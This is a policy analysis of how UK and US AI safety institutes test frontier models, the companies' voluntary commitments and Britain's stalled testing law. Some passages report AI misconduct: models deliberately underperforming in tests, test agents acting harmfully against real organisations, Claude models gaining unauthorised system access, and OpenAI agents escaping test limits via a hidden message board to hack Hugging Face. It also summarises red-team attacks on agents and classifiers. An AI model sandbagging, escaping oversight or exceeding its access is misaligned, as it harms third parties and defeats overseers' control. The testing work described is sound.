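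In its *Early lessons*, UK AISI said that to test better it would need a version of the model with reduced safeguards alongside the one meant for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's testers, including a look at the developer's internal results. A tester who knows what the developer found can tell whether a low score reflects the model or a badly designed test.

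Time was also short. The institute was trying out three levels of testing, where a worrying result at one level led to the next. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard test adds manual work and takes one to two weeks. The most thorough level brings in outside experts and sometimes studies of human volunteers, and can take several weeks. The institute did not yet know how reliably a reassuring result from the light tests ruled out problems that the slower tests would catch.

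To gain time, the institute was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one the company would release. The o1 test shows that the institute would need a way to decide how similar the two models must be, which it admitted it didn't have.

The institute also thought the science was too young for its tests to serve as certificates, as its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year*. They still looked forward to a law that would put the institute on a statutory footing, which they wrote would help give it "the power and independence" it needed.

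### The procedure as a template for law

A mandatory regime could reuse much of this testing procedure. Preregistered plans, separate practice tasks, comparison models and published standard errors would work just as well if companies were required to take part. So would the rule that a worrying result on a light test leads to a deeper one, which would spare most models a long examination. The UK institute has also published its testing software, Inspect, so a regulator would not have to build its own.

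The joint tests had no pass mark, though, and it would be hard to add one. The institutes instead compared each new model with those already available. This makes sense for a single release, because a model that is no more capable than its rivals adds little danger. But the comparison can mislead over a series of releases, since each model may be only slightly better than the last while the total change is large. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months.

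A law would therefore need a threshold tied to harm rather than to competing models. The UK institute had begun work on such thresholds in 2024, and hoped to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing them. But the scores were unstable. On the American AI development tasks, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in the first report and 49% in the second, after the US institute changed the limits on each attempt. On the British apprentice-level tasks, its score rose from 36% to 46% after the number of tasks fell from 14 to 13. With a threshold of 50% on the American tasks or 40% on the British ones, the same model would have been above it in one report and below it in the other, only weeks apart. A legislature would do better to specify how a regulator sets thresholds, and who gets the benefit of the doubt when a score falls within the margin of error, and to leave the numbers out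 of the statute.

The law would also need to set a deadline for testing and define when the testing period begins. If it begins when the company hands over a model, the company gains by submitting one that barely works, because the testers then spend their time on repairs, as they did with o1. If it begins only when the testers accept the model as ready, they can delay a release by objecting to minor faults. In either case, the law would have to require at least a partial retest if the company substantially changes the model afterwards.

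Inconsistencies in the institutes' reports are a good argument for a formal right of reply. The summary of the o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level cyber score as 46%, equal to the best comparison model, while the detailed results give 36%, ten points behind. The Sonnet report gives the June model's AI development score as 48% in one place and 46.2% in another. The o1 report describes nine AI development tasks, but its table lists eight. These inconsistencies did no harm in a research report, but if a regulator had used such figures to block a release, the company would have wanted to see the underlying records and correct them.

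Voluntary testing was set up to keep those records away from companies. The UK AI Safety Institute kept its methods confidential so that nobody could tailor a model to its tests, and it did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate. The companies had promised not to log what the testers did. This secrecy protects the test, but a company that wanted to appeal would have only the regulator's account to examine. An independent reviewer with access to the full transcripts could check that account without revealing the questions to the developer.

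Finally, the companies alone decided what to do about a bad result, such as the weak safeguards of the upgraded Sonnet. TIME reported in January 2025 that the UK institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property. A law could start with a modest requirement, such as a written response before release that explains what the company will change and why it has rejected any other advice. Even from that, the public would have learned more about the Sonnet safeguards than anyone disclosed in 2024. For the most serious findings, the law could require a fix and a second test.

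## Testing since 2025: what companies shared, fixed and withheld

The joint reports of 2024 left out how Anthropic and OpenAI had responded to the institutes' findings. On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of their past year's work with the institutes, including many of the fixes. These accounts are the fullest public record of how trust between the companies and the institutes works in practice. But the companies published them on their own websites, and the institutes added only short statements referring readers to them.

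### Weaknesses found and repaired in 2025

The US institute tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers found the two flaws that the company fixed within one business day. The testers used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. But when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time.

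A repair within a day suggests that the engineers on both sides knew whom to contact. But customers already had the product, so this was a success for testing after release, which a law limited to the weeks before release would not have covered.

The British work began earlier in the development process. In May 2025 the UK institute started attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to cause biological harm, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking the testers out.

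The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the filters that flag harmful content. It did not say how many reports led to no change. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were "substantially strengthened" by the end. Testers could still find attacks that worked across many harmful requests, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who tried.

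Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its own classifiers, which CAISI and AISI tested on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Testers got past early versions by giving the classifiers false information or disguising harmful text. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. One attack exposed a more basic problem, so the company redesigned the safeguards against that whole class of attacks. The testers had recently produced another attack with an automated system, and Anthropic was still using it to improve the safeguards when it published the paper.

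The companies also gave the testers much of what the UK institute had said it was missing in 2024. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on the design of its safeguards and their known vulnerabilities. Testers could see the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. OpenAI shared internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither company mentioned letting the testers fine-tune a model, which the institute had also wanted.

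This is good evidence for the voluntary approach. In about a year, testers went from using a chat interface for a limited period to working almost as part of the companies' own security teams. A legislature listing required materials in 2024 would probably not have thought to include classifier scores.

The work was also an easy test of trust, because a hole in a filter embarrasses the company and helps criminals, so companies and testers both want to close it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presented the American part of the work as a service to the companies, done under instructions to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". The companies' engineers therefore had little reason to hide weaknesses. Neither company described a finding that led it to delay or withhold a model.

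### The scale of testing by 2026

The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including evaluations of leading unreleased models, according to NIST. Evaluations of unreleased models depend most heavily on developers' cooperation, since outsiders may not know the models exist.

The UK institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the British science department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). By then it had more than 100 technical staff and access agreements with the major frontier developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the same report, write that the institute's pre-deployment tests had identified "dozens" of vulnerabilities. The institute itself (UK AISI) says it had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

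These totals are a poor measure of how well the arrangement works. The American figure is for evaluations and the British one is for models, so they can't be compared, and neither government has published how many frontier models were released untested. The British total was already "more than 30" when a minister cited it in October 2025, nine months before the annual report appeared, so it is a poor guide to the recent pace of testing. A count of vulnerabilities would be more useful if the institute also published how many the companies had fixed.

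A government can test some models without the developer's cooperation or consent. UK AISI evaluated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and reported that their cyber skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also worked with the US institute on a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

For closed models, companies' goodwill will probably remain important even if the law requires testing. UK AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform in tests when instructed to. A company that resented compulsory testing could exploit this, and the tester might have trouble telling deliberate underperformance from a real inability.

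Companies also have to trust the testers, as an accident at the UK institute showed. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. The institute had set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, and some of them had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations. Agents went beyond what the testers intended in ten of 122 test runs, according to Mobile Europe. The institute recorded 19 instances, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

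The testers were partly responsible. They had given the models internet access, switched off the cyber classifiers and not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute published an incident report anyway. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more while it ran its own investigation, when it could have blamed the set-up or restricted the institute's access. It had reason to be understanding, because on 30 July it had reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

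Both sides behaved well here, though neither was required to. If testing were mandatory, the victims and the company would want to know who was liable, and lawyers might advise everyone to disclose less. A testing law would need rules on harm to outsiders as well as on leaks of the model.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 went much less smoothly. Whether the company broke its word depends on what it had promised.

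Google was one of 16 organisations that initially agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024 at a summit that Britain hosted with South Korea. Three of the eight numbered commitments bear on outside testing, as the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, shows:

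- Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They "should" also consider results from outside evaluators, including their home governments, "as appropriate".
- Under paragraph VII, companies are open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, with exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information. They share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
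- Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models.

The text sets no deadline for any explanation and does not define deployment. It defines an organisation's home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. Google's headquarters are in California, so the text gave Britain no particular claim to test a Google model, even one that Google DeepMind developed from London.

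Google had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on major new models. Fortune (2025) judged that this promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows what happened after the model's release.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
| --- | --- |
| 25 March | Released the model to the public as "experimental", with no safety report. |
| 3 April | Explained that a report would follow the full production launch, and that it had already run safety tests. |
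| 9 April | Did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK institute had taken part. |
| 16 April | Published a model card (a short document on a model's abilities and limits) that mentioned no outside testers. |
| 28 April | Added detailed test results and a mention of outside testers, without naming them. |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report, again without naming the testers. |
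| 29 August | Confirmed through a spokesperson that the UK institute had received the model, but only after the March release. |

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) at first listed tests under the company's own framework for severe risks but gave no results. The omission mattered because the version Google updated on 9 May shows that the March model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, and it concluded that the model had not reached that level. It sensibly responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, but the public had been using the model for weeks before Google published the results.

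Parliamentarians took up the case in an open letter organised by the British branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, has 63 signatories (news reports said 60), 27 of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures rather than Westminster. The signatories alleged "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and argued that a model is deployed once anyone can use it, whatever its developer calls it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

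Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It then told TIME that the outside groups Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model, and said when the UK institute had received it. The first statement was accurate, but a reader would naturally have taken it to mean that the institute tested the model before release.

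The signatories' best argument concerns paragraph VIII. The words "if at all" allowed Google to answer that no government had tested the model before release. Google did not answer for five months, even when journalists asked directly. It has a technical defence because the paragraph sets no deadline, but a promise to explain is of little use if a company can delay the explanation until most users have moved on to a newer model.

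The case under paragraph I is weaker. Even PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google only of violating its "spirit". Google said it had run its own tests before release, and the text lets companies judge when outside evaluation is appropriate. Google also did not break a known promise to give the UK institute early access, because none was public by then. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain came later, in December of that year.

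In a House of Lords debate on 21 July 2025, Viscount Colville, who later signed the letter, said that companies had agreed at Bletchley not to release frontier models without a safety card explaining who had tested them and how. The Bletchley statement contains no such promise. He was probably thinking of the Seoul text, which is looser. His mistake is understandable, because ministers and companies had described these agreements in stronger terms than the texts used. When asked whether the Gemini case added pressure to put testing on a statutory basis, the minister, Lord Vallance, described the UK institute's work with companies.

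*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability: outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, and some body must be able to require a justification and impose consequences. In this case, nobody in Britain could require Google to explain the release or penalise it for staying silent. Google eventually gave its answer to a magazine that was reporting on the letter.

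Other companies also published safety reports that were thin or late, or published none. Nolan (2025) notes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Meta's report on Llama 4 was similarly thin, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. According to TIME, OpenAI had published its report on a research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first model card. By late August xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, which it released in July. PauseAI's British director said his group had focused on Google because it was nearby.

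### How companies scored on their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in 2024. Its scores are better evidence of how companies generally treat voluntary promises than a single disputed release.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For instance, they split the promise to test models by attacking them into separate questions about internal testing, external testing and whether the tests covered all the promised risks. Two of them independently scored each company on each question, using only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the full group settled the rest by discussion.

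OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September 2023.

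Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with governments, because of their memoranda with the US institute. This may overstate the memoranda's value, because the researchers could credit only what companies had made public. The memoranda were unpublished, so the two companies got credit for announcing agreements whose terms outsiders couldn't check. Google got no credit, although it says it had worked with the UK institute on testing since November 2023.

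Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The 17% figure must be the right one, because the individual scores they describe are too low to average 22.9%. The low scores may partly reflect caution, since publishing every detail of a company's security would help thieves.

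The overall average probably overstates how well the companies did. Fourteen of them received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no products that generated either. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because they may have done much of this work anyway. A company with a good score could still lapse later. Google ranked third on its record up to December 2024, and less than three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

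The researchers recommend precise promises that suit each company's business and that the public can verify. They suggest, for example, that each company report after six months on what it has done. The Gemini dispute supports their call for precision, because a date and a definition of deployment would have settled most of it.

### Access withheld at a government's request

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from testing by the UK institute, a request that became public on 24 September 2026. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason for the US to review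 the models first: "Because they're American companies".

The reversal became public on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days usually given for the interruption are the time between two news reports, so the interruption may have been longer. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

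Britain had little in writing to support a claim to access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published memoranda with the UK government contain no access clause. Britain had sponsored both the Bletchley statement, which gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country, and the Seoul commitments, which favoured home governments. For both companies, the home government was that of the United States. The companies' engineers may have trusted the British testers as much as ever, but that trust did not secure continued access to the models.

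A British law would not fully solve this problem. If Parliament required access before release and the White House asked for a delay, an American company would have to disobey one government or keep its model out of Britain until the two governments agreed.

### Whether companies trust institutions or people

Testing continued while the US institute's mission and leadership changed, which offers some evidence about what the companies trusted. The Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its mission in June 2025, and a month later OpenAI let it attack ChatGPT Agent. Chris Fall was the institute's director in May 2026, according to NIST, but by November it had no permanent leader, ABC News reported.

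Cooperation did not depend on the institute's original mission. Companies may have trusted the technical staff, whose daily work changed less than the institute's name and mission. The new mission may also have suited companies better, because an institute told to protect American developers is a safer partner than one that might become their regulator. Both explanations probably played a part, but the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. If the second did, the good relations of 2025 are a poor guide to how companies would treat an inspector.

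The British case suggests that cooperation depends on the institution, or at least on its staff as a group, more than on its director. The UK institute changed its name in February 2025, and Beaumont (2025) recalls in *Our 2025 year in review* that he became its director later that year. By the end of the year, the institute had completed months of work on OpenAI's safeguards and signed the memorandum with Google DeepMind. It had more than 100 technical staff, so it could change directors without losing most of the people the companies' engineers knew.

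Testing still depends partly on what individual testers know. Anthropic credits long collaboration with giving outside testers the deep knowledge they need to find complex weaknesses, and it kept daily channels open with them during critical periods. When testers leave, an institute keeps its test software and written procedures but loses their sense of where a certain company's filters tend to fail. The administration's reported plan in October 2026 to move three of the US institute's senior officials to the White House could therefore deprive the institute of this kind of knowledge as well as the officials' work.

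The companies also have to consider what a future government might do with the material they share. In 2025 Anthropic gave both institutes documents on weaknesses in its safeguards, and a year later it was in open conflict with the US government. A law could limit how officials use such material and who may receive it, so that engineers could decide how much to disclose without guessing who will run the institute next year.

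## Britain's plan to make the agreements binding

In 2024 the British government planned a law that would have specified what AI companies had to show testers. Before the general election that July, Labour had promised to regulate the companies, and a minister later said the law would turn the existing voluntary agreements into legal duties. In December 2026 another Labour minister argued against such a law on television. The plan stalled, though it was the most direct attempt anyone has made to make the agreements binding.

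### The promise of 2024

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the session of Parliament, was more cautious. The King said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these companies, but none of the roughly 40 bills announced that day was an AI bill.

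Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was more definite in November, telling a Financial Times conference that the voluntary code on testing was working and that the government would make it legally binding the following year. *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, cites media reports of the same plan. The bill would put the companies' existing safety commitments into law and turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but don't run day to day. The Guardian later described it as a short bill that would have required companies to give the institute their models to test.

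Kyle planned simply to make the voluntary agreements binding, but there was no single code for Parliament to copy. The nearest public text was the Seoul summit commitments, which were worded so loosely that a company could have obeyed them as law and still kept its model from the institute. The access agreements themselves were unpublished. The drafters would therefore have had to write the main duty almost from scratch, including which models it covered and when a company had to deliver them. A test case would have come less than five months after Kyle praised the code, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the institute had received it.

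### How the bill grew and then disappeared

The short bill never reached Parliament. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were holding it back while they tried to align with the new Trump administration, and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament.

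Copyright became part of the AI bill because of a separate dispute over whether AI companies may train models on books, music and films without permission. That spring the House of Lords had repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons, demanding that developers disclose the works they use. The bill passed in June without that rule, and ministers looked to settle the matter in the AI bill. A testing duty on its own would have affected a few companies that already accepted testing in principle. By combining it with copyright, ministers made its progress depend on a dispute between two large industries.

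The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill. Kyle had left the technology post in September 2025, and Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. The decision therefore passed to people who had not planned the original bill.

### Renewed pressure in the autumn of 2026

Accidents with AI agents that summer raised the question again. In one of them, in July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

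Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had reported. He accepted that the ability to understand and control AI systems had to advance with their capabilities. In a 23 September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

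Narayan was less open to legislation at the Labour conference that month. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he claimed Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Even if he was right about copyright, his argument applies only to models trained in Britain. The institute mostly tests models trained in America, which British people can use as soon as they are on sale.

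Narayan was partly responding to a separate demand for a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban proposed by Labour MP Alex Sobel, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A minister can reject that ban and still require tests of existing AI systems. Discussing the two together makes a testing law seem more drastic than it is.

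Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses that had its own proposal. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, covers evaluation by regulators before models reach the market in its chapter on problems with existing protections. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. Kyle's original bill was much narrower and would have covered only the most powerful models.

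In October the government offered security measures instead. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reported pledges that treated frontier AI as a question of national security and "democratic power", and asked whether they went far enough. The main bill before Parliament was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy, extends them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules would help potential victims withstand an attack by an AI agent, but the summary includes no duty on developers to let anyone test the agent first.

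### The committee's case for statutory powers

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how those companies worked with the UK institute. Institute staff and senior officials appeared last.

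The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It called the institute's work "invaluable" and credited voluntary cooperation for making it possible, but still wanted legislation because it thought cooperation left too much to the companies. Seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to Labour, the governing party, whose manifesto had covered the issue.

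Of the ten gaps it identified in British policy, five bear directly on testing:

- **Access.** No law gives the institute or anyone else the power to demand a model.
- **Evidence before release.** Developers don't have to produce proof of safety before they release a model. A duty to do so would move part of the burden from the tester, who now has to find the danger, to the company.
- **Independent verification.** No outside body has to check a company's claims about its own safety work.
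- **Internal use.** Controls are weak on what companies do with a model during training and before release, when their own staff and agents may already be using it.
- **The power to stop.** Officials cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment, whatever a test finds.

Kyle's bill, as the press described it, would have closed the first gap and perhaps some of the third. The committee asked for much more, partly because the problem had changed. In 2024, a law on testing before release seemed to cover the point at which models became dangerous. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any release, and a duty that began a few weeks before launch would not have covered them.

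The committee also listed the absence of any definition of acceptable harm. This may be the hardest gap to close, since *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Parliament could still grant a power of access before settling that disagreement, because officials can examine a model without having decided what would count as failing. They would need to decide that before they could fairly stop a release.

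Ministers would also have to decide who holds these powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become an independent regulator that licenses frontier developers. This would give the powers to the body with the expertise, but it would probably make technical exchanges less frank than they were in 2025.

A separate regulator could demand the model and impose penalties while the institute carried on testing and advising. British aviation is divided this way, with the Air Accidents Investigation Branch looking for the causes of accidents without assigning blame and the Civil Aviation Authority enforcing the rules. Separation would work for AI only if the law limited what the institute could pass on. Companies would still treat the testers as inspectors if the regulator saw every finding, but a regulator that saw none would need a second team of specialists, which Britain would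 struggle to hire. The committee insisted that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable, with researchers informing those decisions. A separate regulator fits that principle better than an institute that both measures the risk and rules on it.

### The institute's letter and the government's reply

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, who had the letter published the next day. In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially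 more capable systems", according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The newspaper also attributes to the letter a statement that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the parliamentary transcript reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), those words appear as Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter. The difference matters because the institute's authority rests on measurement, and the quoted passages are more guarded than the prime minister's comment.

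Burnham told MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI and set out four principles, including independent verification. He said experts should be able to check whether developers were managing the risks, and might work inside the companies' laboratories. Embedded experts would see more than the institute does now, including how companies use models before release. But he offered this as the start of an international conversation. He wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

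At home, Burnham asked for cooperation. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It offered companies the institute's expertise to "support them with independent evaluation". The Budget had added £500 million for a package that included frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. None of these measures gave the institute a right to examine a model, so the government still relied on companies to volunteer, even though it had just published a warning that safety techniques might soon be inadequate.

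Within a week, the head of the foreign intelligence agency MI6 had joined the disagreement. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the UK institute's £80 million a year.

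On the BBC the next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation, saying a legal step "would be counterproductive" if it meant Britain lost access to frontier models. Reports differ on what he was rejecting. Business Quarter describes a law requiring independent testing, while Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, describes a law to slow development. Reynolds's quoted words, "a regulatory, a legal step in that regard", could cover either. His argument is much stronger against a law to slow development, because one country couldn't enforce it on laboratories in California and China.

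### Why the bill did not come

Relations with Washington best explain the first delay. Ministers put off the short bill within weeks of President Trump's return to office, and the Guardian reported that they did so to align with his administration. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told the US institute to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so ministers had grounds to expect a hostile response to a British testing law. This evidence is mostly circumstantial, but ministers would be reluctant to admit in public that they had dropped a manifesto promise to please another government.

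Growth policy also weighed against the bill but need not have ended it. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, ministers promised growth zones with better access to power and easier planning approval. They planned to start at Culham, in Oxfordshire, with a data centre that might grow from 100 to 500 megawatts. They were asking AI companies for investment just when they were meant to be drafting rules for them. But according to ControlAI, ministers also promised in the same response to make the institute a statutory body, so they evidently thought then that they could seek investment and legislate too.

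The copyright dispute explains the second delay better than the first, because ministers had already held the bill back before the decision to widen it. The dispute gave them a real reason to wait another year, but it doesn't explain why they didn't return to the short bill when the wide one proved too difficult. They could have legislated on testing alone and left copyright for later, so the wider bill may have been partly a convenient way to put off a promise they didn't want to keep.

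**Satisfaction with voluntary access** is easy to document. Kyle said the code was working. When the institute published its report on trends in frontier AI, Narayan praised "working directly with developers" to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use, as quoted by Computer Weekly. The institute had also become something to show off abroad, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. Yet in 2024 Kyle had argued that Parliament could safely make the code binding because it was working. Satisfaction therefore can't have caused the delay by itself, but it more plausibly made delay easier, because ministers who postponed the bill for other reasons could point out that the testing was happening anyway.

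**Fear of losing access** is the explanation with the clearest ministerial statement behind it, made by Reynolds in December 2026. That statement is good evidence of why the government opposes a law now, but weaker evidence of its reasons in early 2025, when press reports cited the companies' investment and the American government's goodwill. The White House's request in September 2026 that companies withhold models from the institute may have strengthened the fear.

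### Would a testing law cost Britain its access?

Reynolds points out that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China. A developer that disliked a British law could avoid it by not offering its model in Britain. British companies and public services would then lose a tool useful for defending their networks, among other things, while a criminal abroad could still use the model against them. In that case the law would make Britain less safe, which is a serious objection to it.

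Much depends on whether companies would leave Britain. They have sometimes kept products out of a market because of its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union a model that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. At other times they have adapted. When Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, OpenAI changed how it handled users' information and restored the service within about a month. Britain is a smaller market than the European Union, so a threat to leave it is more believable. But a developer that left would give up customers in a rich country where several AI companies have large offices and Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

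The burden of complying also depends on what the law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI already give the institute unreleased models, versions with reduced safeguards and confidential documents. A duty to keep doing this would add little work, and a company would have little reason to leave a market over something it already does voluntarily. Mandatory access wouldn't be new to the companies either, since the European Union already has legal powers to demand it. A power to block a release would be far more threatening, because a single disputed test could delay a product worth billions. Reynolds's warning is therefore a much stronger argument against the committee's proposed power to block models than against a power to require access to them.

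Companies might still object to a modest law because other countries could copy it, each with its own tests and deadlines. Parliament could reduce that problem by accepting tests from a trusted foreign institute. Since 2024, the British medicines regulator has similarly used approvals from selected foreign regulators to speed up its own decisions. Medicines are also a useful comparison for Reynolds, because drug companies often apply to larger markets first and British patients may wait. A few weeks' delay would matter more for an AI model that finds security flaws, especially if attackers already had it.

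Britain can also lose access without passing a law, as it did when the White House intervened in September 2026. A testing law might have kept new models off the British market until Washington relented, whereas the voluntary system left companies free to release them there untested. Reynolds would presumably prefer to have the untested models, while Byrne's committee would have good reason to wait for the tests. The better choice depends on how dangerous the model is, which the government is poorly placed to judge without a test.

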